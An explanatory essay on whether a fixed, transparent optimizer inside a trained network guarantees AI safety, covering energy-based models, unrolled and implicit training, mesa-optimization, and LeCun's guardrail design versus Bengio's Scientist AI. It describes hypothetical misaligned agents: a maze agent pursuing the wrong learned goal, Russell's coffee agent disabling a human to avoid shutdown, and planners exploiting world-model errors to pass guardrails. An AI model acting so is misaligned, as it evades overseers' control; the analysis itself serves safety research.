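# Whether a fixed, transparent optimizer remains a safety guarantee after end-to-end training

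## How a system can answer by running a fixed optimizer, and how it is trained

Most neural networks compute an answer directly. The input passes through a set number of layers, each doing some learned arithmetic, and the last layer outputs the answer. A smaller family of AI systems answers by optimization. Such a system starts from a guess, scores it with a function, and changes it step by step to lower the score. Programmers write the rule for changing the guess. The rule is short, often a single line, and training does not change its form. This rule, run for a set number of steps, is the system's fixed optimizer, and the function it lowers is the inner objective.

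A fixed optimizer is easy to read, which makes it attractive to anyone who wants to know what an AI system is doing, but the inner objective it optimizes can be much harder to read. Programmers may write the objective's formula by hand, training may produce it, or both may contribute. Where training produces it, the same process that improves the system's final answers also determines what the fixed optimizer works on. One view, the decoder view, is that after end-to-end training the fixed optimizer only reads out an answer that the learned parts already hold. Another, the constraint view, is that an explicit objective still limits what the system can output. Which view is nearer the truth depends a good deal on how the training works.

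### Answering directly and answering by descent

A network can remove noise from an image directly, by applying a function f to the noisy image x and returning a clean image y = f(x). *Structured Prediction Energy Networks* (2015) compares this approach with an alternative that defines the answer as the y that minimizes a function E(x, y). The value of E, called the energy, measures how badly a candidate answer y fits the input x, so lower is better.

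Belanger, Yang and McCallum (2017), in *End-to-End Learning for Structured Prediction Energy Networks*, built an image denoiser of this sort. Its energy is the sum of two terms. The first, which they wrote by hand, is the squared distance between the answer y and the noisy image. The second is a small convolutional network with learned weights that gives high values to images unlike clean ones. The system searches for a y that makes the sum low. On depth images from a Kinect sensor, this approach reached a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 40.4 (higher is better), against 37.0 for a direct network of similar architecture.

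If there were only a few possible answers, a program could score them all. Images are far too numerous for that, so the system goes downhill from wherever it starts:

y(k+1) = y(k) − η∇E(x, y(k))

Here y(k) is the guess after k steps, and ∇E is the gradient of the energy with respect to the guess, the direction in which the energy rises fastest. If we picture energy as height, the minus sign makes each step go downhill, and the step size η sets how far it goes. A learned inner objective gives every candidate answer a height, and these heights form the learned landscape, which changes with each input.

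The starting point y(0), called the initialization, may be random, set by hand or learned. In a landscape that is a single bowl, every start leads to the same bottom, given enough steps of a suitable size. This is called path independence. Many learned landscapes have several valleys. Dai and Du (2026) point out in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* that in such landscapes the descent may miss the lowest point and the initialization can change the final prediction significantly. The initialization also matters in a single bowl if the descent stops early, because the guess is still near where it began. Stopping after a few steps, before reaching a minimum, is called truncated optimization. It is common practice, and some of the denoisers that Belanger and his co-authors trained take only three steps.

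The two ways of answering can also be equivalent. Dai and Du give the example of the energy ‖y − f(x)‖²/2σ², where f is an ordinary direct network and σ is a positive constant. Its only minimum is f(x), so a system could run a flawless descent on this energy and return exactly what f had computed before the descent began. We can therefore infer little from an optimizer's presence about how much it contributes to the answer.

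### Which parts training can change

Belanger and colleagues write their whole system in one formula, and it serves well as an inventory:

y(T) = Init(F(x)) − Σ η(t)∇E(y(t); F(x))

F is a network that turns the input x into features that the energy uses. Init predicts the initialization from the same features. E is the energy, and η(t) is the step size at step t. Training can adjust all of these. F is pretrained by training Init(F(x)) as a direct predictor, so the descent in this system begins from an answer that a direct network has already produced.

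The step that turns the optimizer's output into an answer can be learned too. In *Energy-Based Reasoners* (Chen, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026), the descent acts on a latent state, a list of numbers with no meaning fixed in advance, and a learned decoder turns that state into an answer, such as a completed Sudoku grid. Someone watching the descent would need the decoder to know what answer the numbers stand for.

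The form of the rule stays fixed. The system takes the gradient, scales it, subtracts it, and repeats. Pineda, Fan and colleagues (2022) divide fixed from learned parts in much the same way in *Theseus*, a software library for robotics and computer vision. Users pick a standard solver and leave it unchanged, while neural networks may supply the costs that the solver adds up, the weights that balance those costs, and the initialization. *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (2026) counts the step size among the learned parameters, so "fixed" does not always cover every number in the rule. Belanger and colleagues also allowed learned step sizes, but they chose not to replace the gradient step itself with a learned recurrent network because that would make the energy harder to interpret.

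Systems differ in what they mostly learn. The models in *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues, 2025) start each prediction from random noise and learn the energy. Model-agnostic meta-learning, a method for adapting a network quickly to new tasks, instead learns the starting point.

### Unrolled training

The system involves two optimizations. One runs every time the system answers and changes the guess y. The other, outer training, happens beforehand and changes the system's parameters to lower an outer loss, which measures how far the final answers are from the right ones.

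Outer training depends on how a small change in each parameter would alter the final answer. Unrolled training calculates this by treating every step of the fixed optimizer as a layer, so ten steps of descent become a ten-layer network in which all the layers share one energy function, E. The computer runs the steps forward, keeps the intermediate guesses, and applies the chain rule backwards from the last step to the first. Each step already contains a gradient of E, so the backward pass needs second derivatives of E. Belanger and colleagues observe that the finished system takes in x and returns a prediction just as a direct network does, and standard methods can train it.

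An example with one number for an answer shows what gets adjusted. Let the energy be

E = ½a(y − b)²

This function is a parabola with its minimum at b and curvature a. With a = 1, b = 0 and a starting point of y(0) = 1, the initial gradient is a(y − b) = 1. One step of size 0.5 then gives y(1) = 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

Now suppose that the right answer is 3. The outer loss is ½(y(1) − 3)², and its slope with respect to y(1) is 0.5 − 3 = −2.5. A small increase in a lowers y(1) by half as much, and a small increase in b or y(0) raises y(1) by half as much. Multiplying these rates by −2.5 gives outer-loss gradients of 1.25 for a, −1.25 for b and −1.25 for y(0). Outer training moves each quantity against its gradient, so the bowl flattens, and its minimum and the starting point both move towards 3. With an outer step size of 0.1, the new values are a = 0.875, b = 0.125 and y(0) = 1.125. The update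 rule is unchanged, but the same single step now returns 0.6875.

Suppose training adjusts only one of the quantities until y(1) is exactly 3. If it moves only the minimum, b ends at 5. If it moves only the start, y(0) ends at 6. If it changes only the curvature, a ends at −4, which turns the energy curve upside down and leaves it with no minimum. All three systems have zero outer loss, and in all three the optimizer lowers the energy as it steps to 3, but 3 is not the minimum in any of them. With ten steps instead of one, the answers would be roughly 5, roughly 0 and 59,049.

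Training has fitted the energy landscape to an optimizer that takes one step from a particular starting point. Belanger and colleagues regard this fit as an advantage, because the energy is "precisely tuned for a particular test-time energy minimization procedure". They also found it important to use the same number of steps in training and at test time. They concede that with very few steps "we lose the contract" that the system is minimizing its energy at all, but they consider this acceptable if the predictions are accurate. In their denoising experiments, three steps did better than twenty.

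Later designs try to fit the energy landscape less tightly to one optimizer schedule. Gladstone and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both vary the step size and the number of steps at random during training. Chen and colleagues say this is meant to keep the energy from relying on a single schedule. They also add a term to the outer loss that encourages the latent state to settle when the decoded answer is right and discourages it from settling when the answer is wrong. To save memory, they backpropagate through only the last few steps of each stretch of descent. This shortens only the backward pass, so it differs from truncated optimization. The resulting landscape should make sense over a wider range of steps, but outer training still shapes it through the optimizer.

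### Differentiating at the solution

Implicit differentiation does away with the steps. Suppose that the optimizer runs all the way to a minimum y*. The gradient of the energy is zero there. If some parameter θ changes a little, y* has to shift so that the gradient stays zero, and this requirement alone fixes the size of the shift:

dy*/dθ = −(∂²E/∂y²)⁻¹ ∂²E/∂y∂θ

Implicit differentiation uses the conditions that define the solution y*, so the gradient does not depend on how the optimizer reached it. *Learning to Optimize by Differentiable Programming* (2026) contrasts this with unrolling, which differentiates through the algorithm's steps.

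In the bowl, the minimum is y* = b. Changing b changes the answer by the same amount, and the curvature and starting point have no effect. The outer loss has slope −3 at y* = 0, which gives the last row of the table below. The other rows come from unrolling the same example.

| Method | Gradient for a | Gradient for b | Gradient for y(0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unrolled step | 1.25 | −1.25 | −1.25 |
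| Ten unrolled steps | 0.029 | −2.996 | −0.003 |
| At the solution | 0 | −3 | 0 |

The middle row is already close to the bottom one. More generally, *Expressive Power of Implicit Models* (2025) states that the unrolled gradient converges to the implicit one as the number of steps grows. This assumes that the descent settles down, which it never does on the upside-down bowl, for example.

In practice, the choice of method often depends on the computing resources it needs. Pineda and colleagues compared the methods on the task of estimating an object's position from touch as a robot hand pushes it. As they allowed the solver more steps, unrolling's memory use rose from about 34 to 262 megabytes, while implicit differentiation's stayed near 28. Implicit differentiation also gave the lowest validation loss, although they caution that this ranking probably depends on the application. However,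 implicit differentiation requires the solver to reach an actual minimum. Belanger and colleagues judged it unreliable without exact minimization, which is rarely possible when the energy is a deep network with many local minima.

The decoder view is somewhat weaker in this setting because outer training gets no gradient for the starting point. Training therefore can't store an answer there, and it can't exploit an early stop. The system's output is at least a resting point of its stated objective. But training can still move the minimum as freely as before. If a network computes b from the input, the result is Dai and Du's bowl again, and the answer is in the learned part. Any real limit has to come from a part of the objective that training can't change, such as a hand-written term.

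### Training the parts separately

Contrastive methods can also fit an energy without passing any gradient through the descent. They lower the energy of correct answers found in the data and raise the energy of other candidates. In the bowl, a successful contrastive method would put the minimum at the right answer, 3, regardless of which optimizer is used later. The optimizer would then need several steps to get close to that minimum, since one step from y(0) = 1 would give 2 and ten steps would give 2.998.

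An energy that is meaningful independently of its optimizer can be reused. Dai and Du describe adding an energy for plausible robot movements to one for reaching a destination and one for avoiding obstacles, without retraining, though someone has to choose how much weight to give each.

Parts trained separately may not work together. In *Reasoning as Energy Minimization over Structured Latent Trajectories*, Johansson (2026) trained an encoder and decoder on correct answers and separately trained an energy over the latent states. On logic puzzles with five variables, decoding the encoder's output directly satisfied about 95% of the clauses. After descent on the energy, the figure was about 56%, even though the energy fell as intended. Johansson attributes this mainly to the descent moving the latent state into regions not covered in the decoder's training. This is a single-author preprint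 on toy problems, and it proposes repairs without reporting how well they work. Still, the drop shows that the optimizer changed the answers rather than merely reading out stored ones.

The argument that the fixed optimizer has become a decoder is strongest for unrolled training with few steps and a learned start. It is weaker for implicit differentiation, and weakest where the energy was developed without reference to the optimizer, although a separately trained energy can still be wrong. Designers who want accuracy tend to move towards the case where the argument is strongest. Pineda and colleagues criticize earlier robotics systems for training their components on a substitute loss instead of the loss that mattered. Belanger and colleagues, working on labelling who did what to whom in a sentence, could not beat a simpler baseline until they trained their energy through the descent itself.

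## The safety claim and the objection to it

The idea that a hand-written optimizer could make an AI system safer came from a worry that training might produce a neural network that runs a search of its own. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) named this possibility mesa-optimization in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They define an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it. A trained network that does this is a mesa-optimizer, and no programmer specified its objective.

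Hubinger and his co-authors illustrate the danger with an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. The programmers reward it for reaching a door. In these mazes, an agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things earn the same reward, so training doesn't favor either. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, the agent that seeks red things would navigate competently to the wrong place. They call the task of making the learned objective match the training objective the inner alignment problem.

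### Writing the search by hand

In *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, a post based on part of the paper, the same authors use a toy model to explain why training might produce a search at all. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of candidate policies. Suppose training can supply P bits in total and must prepare the system for N situations, each of which needs a different policy. If the trained system also searches, adding x bits in each situation, and training spends f(x) bits on producing that search, each situation gets

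(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose training has P = 1,000 bits of optimization to divide among situations, and building a search that supplies x = 20 bits in each situation uses f(x) = 200 of them. With 10 situations, each gets 100 bits with or without the search. With 1,000 situations, each gets 20.8 bits with the search and 1 bit without it. The authors concede that the model makes many questionable simplifications, but it shows why varied tasks might favor systems that search when they answer.

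In what the 2019 paper calls hard-coded optimization, programmers write the search and training produces only the objective that it works on. Because the system already has a search, learning another one improves its performance less. The paper's example is Monte Carlo tree search, which looks ahead through possible moves in games such as Go. It also mentions Universal Planning Networks, which plan by built-in gradient descent.

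This is a modest claim about safety. When a reader asked how hard-coding would help if the danger lies in a misaligned objective, Hubinger and colleagues replied that it might prevent mesa-optimization, not that it would make a system more aligned. Elsewhere in the discussion of the post, they say that systems with hard-coded optimization aren't mesa-optimizers. A maze agent with a hand-written search and a learned objective that rewards redness would therefore not count as a mesa-optimizer, even though it would still go to the wrong place.

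Vladimir Mikulik, one of the co-authors, saw control as a further benefit. With a hand-written optimizer, programmers know where the objective is, so they can train it directly towards a goal they want or force it to take a certain form. In a network that has learned both the search and the objective, it is hard to tell which weights represent the objective. Mikulik granted that a learned objective might still be very wrong on unfamiliar inputs. He also assumed that the parts of the system learn what their designers intend, with no second optimizer forming inside them. This assumption conflicts with the decoder view, in which a network meant to supply an objective may end up supplying the answer.

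David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, took up the suggestion a few years later, after looking for systems designed with an optimizer inside a neural network. He reasoned that if optimizing at answer time makes systems more capable, someone will build optimizers into them or training will produce them by accident, and that people can better understand and control the ones they engineer. This helps only if the engineered optimizer performs as well as a learned one, since otherwise a system could still perform better by learning its own. He didn't claim that hard-coding an optimizer rules out learned ones, and he wasn't confident enough to recommend the work as a research direction. Many of the systems he collected pass gradients through the built-in solver to the networks around it, which may be why they perform well but also makes their objectives harder to trust.

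### LeCun's guardrails

Yann LeCun makes a much stronger claim. LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta and now executive chairman of AMI Labs, wants AI systems to plan their actions by minimizing explicit objectives. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a set of lecture slides, lays out the design. A perception module turns sensor data into a representation s(0) of the state of the world. A world model predicts the next state, s(t+1), from the current state and an imagined action. A task objective C measures how far the final predicted state is from the goal, and guardrail objectives G score the states along the way. The planner then searches for the sequence of actions that minimizes

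C(s(T)) + Σ G(s(t))

Here the actions are the answer, the planner is the fixed optimizer, and the sum is the inner objective. The planner may use gradient descent, tree search or other standard methods. LeCun describes the guardrails as "immutable objective terms that ensure safety". In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he contrasts systems that are safe by design with large language models (LLMs), which developers make safe by fine-tuning.

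He went further in a July 2025 conversation, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025). He said that in his architecture "the system can do nothing else but accomplish this objective subject to the guardrails", which makes it "safe by construction". But he also said that designing or training the objectives and guardrails so that the system does nothing dangerous is "not a solved problem". So he is claiming that if the objectives and guardrails are right, the system will follow them.

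LeCun compared the chance of an AI system doing something dangerous with the chance of a jetliner blowing up, which he said is tiny because engineers have worked for decades on the reliability of jet engines and aircraft. That is a good reason to trust jetliners, but it has more to do with long experience than with the form of the design. He also complained that a prompt specifies an LLM's objective only weakly, because the prompt's effect depends entirely on the model's training. The same is true of a learned inner objective, since a programmer can point to the network that computes it and still not know which answers score well under it.

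### Bengio's alternative

LeCun restated his position in a February 2026 reply to Yoshua Bengio, quoted in the blog post *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026). According to LeCun, Bengio had told a summit in Delhi that AI systems should make predictions without any goal, because goals could give them dangerous drives. LeCun disagreed: "I don't think any system can do anything useful without an objective." Both consider LLMs unsafe, but LeCun says this is because LLMs have no objectives and merely emulate the people who wrote their training text. He wants systems that can only fulfil the goals people give them, within guardrails that they must obey "by construction".

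*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces an earlier exchange that shows why an explicit objective may not reassure everyone. The computer scientist Stuart Russell described an agent whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human might switch the agent off before it gets the coffee, but the agent has a button that disables the human. Russell pointed out that the optimal plan includes pressing the button, however small the chance that the human will switch the agent off. Bengio asked LeCun for his response.

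Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of a switch-off is p. Leaving the button alone is worth 1 − p on average, while pressing it is worth 1. If programmers add a guardrail term that subtracts c for pressing, then pressing is worth 1 − c, and the agent still presses whenever p is greater than c. A rule that excludes pressing from the allowed plans works for every p. LeCun's slides describe guardrails as terms in a sum, which a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh, but in conversation he described them as constraints, which exclude a plan regardless of its gains. His claim requires constraints, or penalties large enough to have the same effect.

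In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that seeks to understand the world without pursuing goals in it, and suggests using such systems as monitors and guardrails for AI agents. His organization, LawZero, appointed a board and an advisory council in January 2026 to guide this research (Fortune, 2026). In an interview for Wiblin (2026), *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, Bengio said the stakes are high enough to justify trying several approaches.

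The safety case for Scientist AI depends on the absence of goals, so it doesn't need a fixed optimizer. The problem with end-to-end training would arise only if engineers built the system's inference network, which answers questions, to refine a draft answer in steps. In one hypothetical design, each step would raise a score meant to represent the answer's probability. If outer training passed gradients back through those steps, it could fit the score to the refinement procedure. The final answers might then be accurate even though the score was no longer a trustworthy probability. That would matter a good deal in a system meant to warn people how likely an action is to cause harm. Engineers could reduce the risk by training the score separately and checking it against outcomes.

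### What a guarantee could promise

The claim that a fixed optimizer guarantees safety could mean any of three things. The easiest to guarantee is that the written procedure runs. Anyone can check this by reading the code and watching it execute, but it guarantees little about the result. With Dai and Du's bowl, for example, the procedure runs exactly as written, but a direct network has already determined where the minimum is.

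Another possible guarantee is that the system satisfies its stated constraints. For example, a robot arm might never exceed a given speed, even if its objective is otherwise flawed. This requires the constraint to apply to the system's final actions and the optimizer to enforce it even when stopped early.

The most ambitious safety claim is that the system pursues only the stated objective. This requires that the learned parts contain no other objective that steers the outcome, and that the stated objective means what its designers think it means. If the objective is a sum that includes a learned network, the formula specifies little about what the system optimizes.

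| Author | The written procedure runs | Stated constraints hold | The system pursues only the stated objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger and colleagues | Yes | Not promised | Not promised; hard-coding may make learned optimizers less likely |
| Mikulik | Yes | Not promised; programmers can try to enforce a form on the objective | Not promised; the objective is easier to find and train |
| davidad | Yes | Not promised | Not promised; an engineered optimizer is easier to understand |
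| LeCun | Yes | Yes, if the guardrails are right | Yes, "by construction" |
| Bengio | Not part of the proposal | Not promised for the system's own answers | No; the aim is a system without goals |

LeCun is alone in promising all three, and even his constraints cover less than they seem to. The guardrails score predicted states, so if the world model wrongly predicts that an action is harmless, the plan satisfies every guardrail and still does harm. LeCun also wants the system to plan in a learned representation that leaves out details it can't predict (LeCun and Manyika, 2026, *Learning Abstractions*), and a guardrail can't penalize a harm that the representation leaves out. The guardrails are "immutable" only in their formulas, because training determines what the inputs to those formulas stand for.

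### The objection

The decoder view turns these doubts into a general argument. It applies to systems whose designers train the learned parts through the optimizer, and it goes as follows:

1. The optimizer's code determines how it moves. Where it ends up also depends on the inner objective and the initialization.
2. End-to-end training adjusts the inner objective, and often the initialization, by passing gradients back through the optimizer.
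3. The outer loss scores only final answers. It doesn't distinguish between a landscape whose low points are good answers and a landscape that merely leads the optimizer to a good answer by the time it stops.
4. The learned parts can be expressive enough to work out the answer themselves.
5. Training will tend to make them do so, because a few fixed steps can contribute only a little.
6. Therefore, after end-to-end training the fixed optimizer only reads out an answer that the learned parts already hold, and its readable code gives no assurance about that answer.

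The earlier one-number example supports the third premise, since three different systems had zero outer loss but none had its minimum at the right answer. The fourth premise has support from a proof that one gradient step, applied to a deep enough network, can express any learning algorithm.

The argument depends most on its fifth premise, which has the least support. Hubinger and colleagues offer some support by arguing that penalizing computation at answer time should favor doing the work in advance, during training. Stopping an optimizer after three steps severely limits computation at answer time. But their argument is a hypothesis about what training favors, and it doesn't imply that the optimizer will have nothing left to do.

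Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, distinguishes between direct and amortized optimization. In direct optimization, a system searches for a high-scoring answer to each case it is given. In amortized optimization, training fits a function that maps inputs straight to answers, so most of the work of finding good answers happens during training, and the system only has to evaluate the function to answer. A chess program that searches through possible moves uses direct optimization, while a network that outputs a good move without searching uses amortized optimization. Many systems combine the two. In Millidge's terms, the decoder view is that end-to-end training turns a system that looks like a direct optimizer into an amortized one.

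If this is right, the risk is of a different kind. A strong direct optimizer may find extreme answers its designers never imagined, which is Russell's worry in the coffee example. An amortized system is less likely to do that, because it mostly repeats patterns that worked in training. But LeCun's argument assumes that the objective in the code explains almost everything the system does, and in an amortized system it would explain little.

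### The constraint view's reply

A defender of the constraint view can accept that the objective and starting point determine where the optimizer ends up. Programmers can write part of the objective and choose the starting point at random, which leaves training with less to adjust. In the denoiser that Belanger and colleagues built, training can't change the formula of the hand-written term, but it can make the learned term large enough to outweigh the hand-written one. How much the hand-written term limits the outcome therefore depends on how large the learned term can become.

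The premise that gradients pass through the optimizer is false of some systems, and LeCun's could be one of them. To learn a world model, he trains an encoder and a predictor together, with the predictor forecasting the representation of what comes next. This doesn't require running the planner, so the success of a plan doesn't have to send any gradient back into the world model. Training an encoder this way doesn't push it to hide dangerous states from the guardrails. LeCun does recommend using reinforcement learning to adjust the world model or the critic when a plan fails to produce the predicted result. Failed plans can then shape the learned parts, but this doesn't require gradients through the planner.

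Separate training removes only one source of failure. The planner still searches for actions with low predicted cost, and some actions have a low predicted cost because the world model's predictions about them are wrong. A more thorough search will find more of these actions.

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI alignment, criticizes another part of LeCun's design, the cost. Alongside a hand-written intrinsic cost, LeCun includes a critic, a trained module that estimates future costs. The planner therefore minimizes a total that is partly learned, even if the intrinsic cost never changes. Byrnes argues that the critic's estimates may depart from the intrinsic cost in situations unlike those in training, and that the system would then act on the wrong estimates. This is the inner alignment problem again, in a system whose optimizer is entirely hand-written. He also thinks LeCun has no adequate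 plan for writing an intrinsic cost that would make a very capable system care about people. Byrnes's criticism doesn't depend on end-to-end training, so training the parts separately wouldn't answer it.

The outer loss can also penalize violations at intermediate steps as well as scoring the final answer, and designers can vary the number of steps during training. These measures make some shortcuts score worse, but designers still can't be sure that no shortcuts remain, because training selects whatever does well on the new loss.

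A proof that the learned parts *can* compute the answer also doesn't show that they *do*. We can't tell from Johansson's experiment whether they do, because he trained the energy separately. The question for end-to-end systems is how often training results in the learned parts computing the answer.

The toy model from Hubinger and his co-authors gives some support to both views. When situations vary too much for training to prepare for each one, working on the case at hand is more useful, and a built-in optimizer offers an easy way to do it. We should then expect training to use the optimizer rather than bypass it. When the test cases resemble the training cases and the optimizer takes only a few steps, preparing answers in advance works better. The fifth premise is probably true of some systems and false of others, depending largely on the task and the number of steps.

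Even where the decoder view is right about how a system computes, its conclusion about safety doesn't always follow. Suppose the learned parts of the one-number system hold the answer 3, but the programmers have added a final operation that replaces anything above 2 with 2. The system returns 2, even though the optimizer only read out a stored answer. The limit would hold for any learned objective and any starting point, because it applies to the output.

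LeCun's promise about guardrails could hold in this form despite the objection, even if his promise that the system pursues only the stated objective did not. But few of the things people want from a guardrail are as simple as keeping a number no greater than 2. Programmers can define a limit on a motor's speed using a sensor's measurement. To enforce "Do not injure anyone", however, an optimizer first needs some way to recognize people and injuries, and in LeCun's design that recognition is learned.

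## Mathematical results showing that a fixed optimizer need not limit what is computed

The decoder view assumes that the learned parts of a system can work out an answer by themselves, leaving the fixed optimizer with nothing to decide. A little algebra shows that this is possible. Let f be any network at all, and define the energy

E(x, y) = ½‖y − f(x)‖²

The gradient with respect to y is y − f(x), so one gradient step of size 1 gives

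y − (y − f(x)) = f(x)

This is again Dai and Du's bowl-shaped energy, with a step size that takes the optimizer to the bottom in one move. The starting point cancels out, so the system proposes whatever plans f proposes, safe or dangerous.

Any function that a network can compute can therefore also be computed by a system that runs gradient descent on an explicit objective. We can't rule out any behavior just by knowing that a system has this form.

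The step size doesn't have to be 1, because training can compensate for a different one by scaling the energy. In *Generic Methods for Optimization-Based Modeling*, Domke (2012) set the step size to 1 in all his experiments and noted that, for plain gradient descent, learning still adjusted the effective step size by changing the energy's magnitude.

f also doesn't have to be visible in the code. A reader would notice a squared distance to a network's output, but a general network that takes in x and y and returns a single number can approximate that distance. *Meta-Learning and Universality* (Finn and Levine, 2017) cites a 1990 proof that, under mild assumptions, a network with one hidden layer can approximate a function and its derivatives together, and a descent step uses only the derivatives.

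This wrapped predictor looks like a well-behaved optimizer. Its energy falls, it stops at a true minimum, and it reaches the same answer from every starting point. This last property, path independence, therefore can't refute the decoder view.

### Stopping before the minimum

The wrapped predictor's objective is at least accurate, since its minimum is the answer the system gives. With truncated optimization, the answer can differ from the minimum. In the earlier one-number example, the energy ½(y − 5)² gave the right answer, 3, after one step of size 0.5 from a start of 1. The outer loss was zero, so training would not change the energy, but anyone who read it would have expected the system to answer 5.

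More steps shrink the discrepancy. Each step halves the distance to the minimum, so a system that must output 3 after k steps from 1 needs its minimum at

3 + 2/(2ᵏ − 1)

That is 5 for one step, 3.67 for two, 3.29 for three and 3.002 for ten. The 2 in the numerator is the distance from the starting point to the right answer. The objective is therefore most misleading for inputs where that distance is largest.

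Choosing the starting point at random, as a defender of the constraint view might suggest, has an odd effect here. If the bowl has curvature a and its minimum at b, one step of size 0.5 outputs

(1 − 0.5a)·y(0) + 0.5a·b

When y(0) varies, the output can be 3 every time only if a = 2 and b = 3. The objective is then accurate, but the system is a wrapped predictor, which jumps straight to a value that the learned parts have fixed. So for a single bowl with adjustable curvature, random starts correct the misleading objective by making the optimizer redundant.

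Passing gradients back through only the last K steps doesn't help. *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* bounds the error this introduces when the inner objective is strongly convex (it curves upwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount) and the steps are small enough. The bound shrinks geometrically as K grows and is proportional to how far the final answer is from the right one. When the answer is right, the truncated and full gradients are both zero, so training with either can stop while the inner objective's minimum is in the wrong place.

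Domke truncated the optimizer because implicit differentiation needs an accurate minimum at every training step, and finding one takes a lot of computation. He defined the system's answer as whatever a fixed number of steps returns, and used unrolled training. He rejected running the optimizer until it met a convergence threshold, because the answer might then have no derivative with respect to the parameters.

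He tested this on a small set of black-and-white images with added noise, where the system had to recover each pixel's original value. With few steps, the truncated systems did worse than one trained by full minimization. With 15 steps, two of the three optimizers did about as well as full minimization. These were gradient descent with momentum and LBFGS, which estimates curvature from past gradients. Test errors for both, and for full minimization, were between 12.7% and 13.0%.

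Training did not fully make up for the missing steps, probably because of the form of the energy. Domke used a quadratic energy that linked each pixel only to its immediate neighbors. Each step of gradient descent can carry information only one pixel further, so after three steps from a fixed start, a pixel's label can't depend on anything ten pixels away, whatever the learned weights. The energy could not include a network f that takes the whole image as input. By contrast, Belanger and colleagues put a convolutional network in their denoiser's energy and found that three steps did better than twenty.

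### When a wrong model predicts better

An answering procedure can be inexact in ways other than stopping early. Wainwright (2006) proved in *Inconsistent parameter estimation in Markov random fields* that a wrong model can give better predictions than the true one when the procedure is inexact. A Markov random field is a probability model of many linked variables, such as the pixels of an image. In Wainwright's problem, a system learns such a model from clean samples and then uses it to recover a new sample from a noisy observation.

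The recovery step needs the probability of each value of each variable, called a marginal. Computing these exactly is infeasible for most large models whose links form loops. Wainwright approximated them by solving an easier, convex problem with a single solution, and he used the same approximation to fit the model.

Suppose a variable equals 1 in 60% of the samples, but the approximation returns 70% when it runs on the true model. Wainwright's fitting method looks for parameters that make the approximation return 60%. Even with unlimited data, these generally aren't the true parameters. But if the new observation is pure noise, the best prediction depends only on the marginals. The approximation then gives exactly that prediction with the fitted parameters, instead of the 70% it would return with the true ones, because the error in the model cancels the error in the approximation.

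At the other extreme, with an almost noiseless observation, the model hardly matters because the system can copy the observation. For noise levels between these extremes, Wainwright proved an upper limit on how much accuracy the method loses compared with the best possible predictor. The limit depends on the procedure being stable, meaning that a small change in the parameters produces only a small change in the marginals.

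In simulations with 64 variables, his method was stable throughout. A similar method based on ordinary belief propagation, a standard way of approximating marginals, did slightly better when the variables were weakly linked. When the links were strong, its squared error rose to as much as 50% above the optimum. The simulations fitted a separate model for each approximation and didn't test the true model with an approximate procedure. The case for preferring the wrong model therefore depends on the proof, which is most conclusive when the observation is very noisy.

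Domke (2011), in *Parameter Learning with Truncated Message-Passing*, found a similar practical benefit for message passing, which computes approximate marginals in repeated rounds. Training the parameters to suit a fixed number of rounds slightly improved accuracy on a standard image-labelling benchmark when the system also ran very few rounds at test time.

Wainwright's result makes it harder to treat a misleading objective as a training failure that better data would fix. In his very noisy case, unlimited data still leads to the wrong model, and using the true model with the same procedure would make predictions worse. But the learned model still has a clear meaning when paired with the procedure, because someone who knows the procedure can run it on the model and recover the correct marginals.

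### One gradient step as a message

Finn and Levine studied model-agnostic meta-learning, in which outer training chooses a network's starting weights. The fixed optimizer then changes those weights to reduce the inner objective, which is the network's loss on a few labelled examples. The adapted network receives a test input x* and returns an answer.

Finn and Levine proved that a system can do more than what we ordinarily call learning from examples, even when programmers choose the loss and the update rule. With suitable starting weights, a deep enough network can use a single gradient step to approximate any continuous function of the training input x, its label y and the test input x*, over a bounded range. After an example with the label 3, the system could predict 3, −3 or 9 for a similar input, depending on its starting weights.

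The proof uses a network with a feature extractor, followed by N linear layers and an output network. Depth is necessary because one gradient step can make only a rank-one change to each weight matrix. The gradient for a matrix is the outer product of two vectors, the layer's input and the error propagated back to that layer. With N matrices in a row, the combined change can have rank N.

The vector passing through the linear layers has three blocks, which keep the forward and backward information apart:

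- One carries features of the input forwards. Before the step, the output network gives this block zero weight, so no error signal comes back through it.
- Another contains only zeros before the step. The output network reads it linearly, so the error signal sent back through it contains the label.
- The last is a single number that starts at zero. The gradient step moves it, so it indicates whether the step has happened. Without it, the construction would treat x and x* symmetrically and could not represent every function of the two.

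After the step, when the test input arrives, the block that was zero contains

−α Σ A(i)·e(y)·k(i)(x, x*)

Here α is the step size and e(y) is the error signal, a linear function of the label. Finn and Levine divide the pairs of x and x* into cells. They set k(i) to 1 if the pair falls in cell i and to 0 otherwise, and choose A(i) to copy the label into slot i. The result is a long vector with one filled slot, whose position identifies the training and test inputs to within a cell and whose content identifies the label.

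For example, two possible training inputs and two possible test inputs require four slots. With a label of 3 and a step size of 0.1, the vector might be (0, 0, 0.3, 0). Once the vector is no longer zero, the output network switches to a different function, which can map it to any answer.

The gradient here carries information to the output network. If the step went uphill, the slot would hold −0.3 instead of 0.3, and an output network built for the reversed sign could still recover the 3. Finn and Levine point out that their construction can produce any desired function even if the gradient points in the wrong direction. Even when the code is ordinary gradient descent on a prediction loss, a step can increase the loss on the example it came from, because the output network switches functions.

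With several training examples, the optimizer averages their gradients, which loses the order of the examples. The theorem then covers every function of the examples that doesn't depend on their order, though for continuous labels it requires that no two examples share an input.

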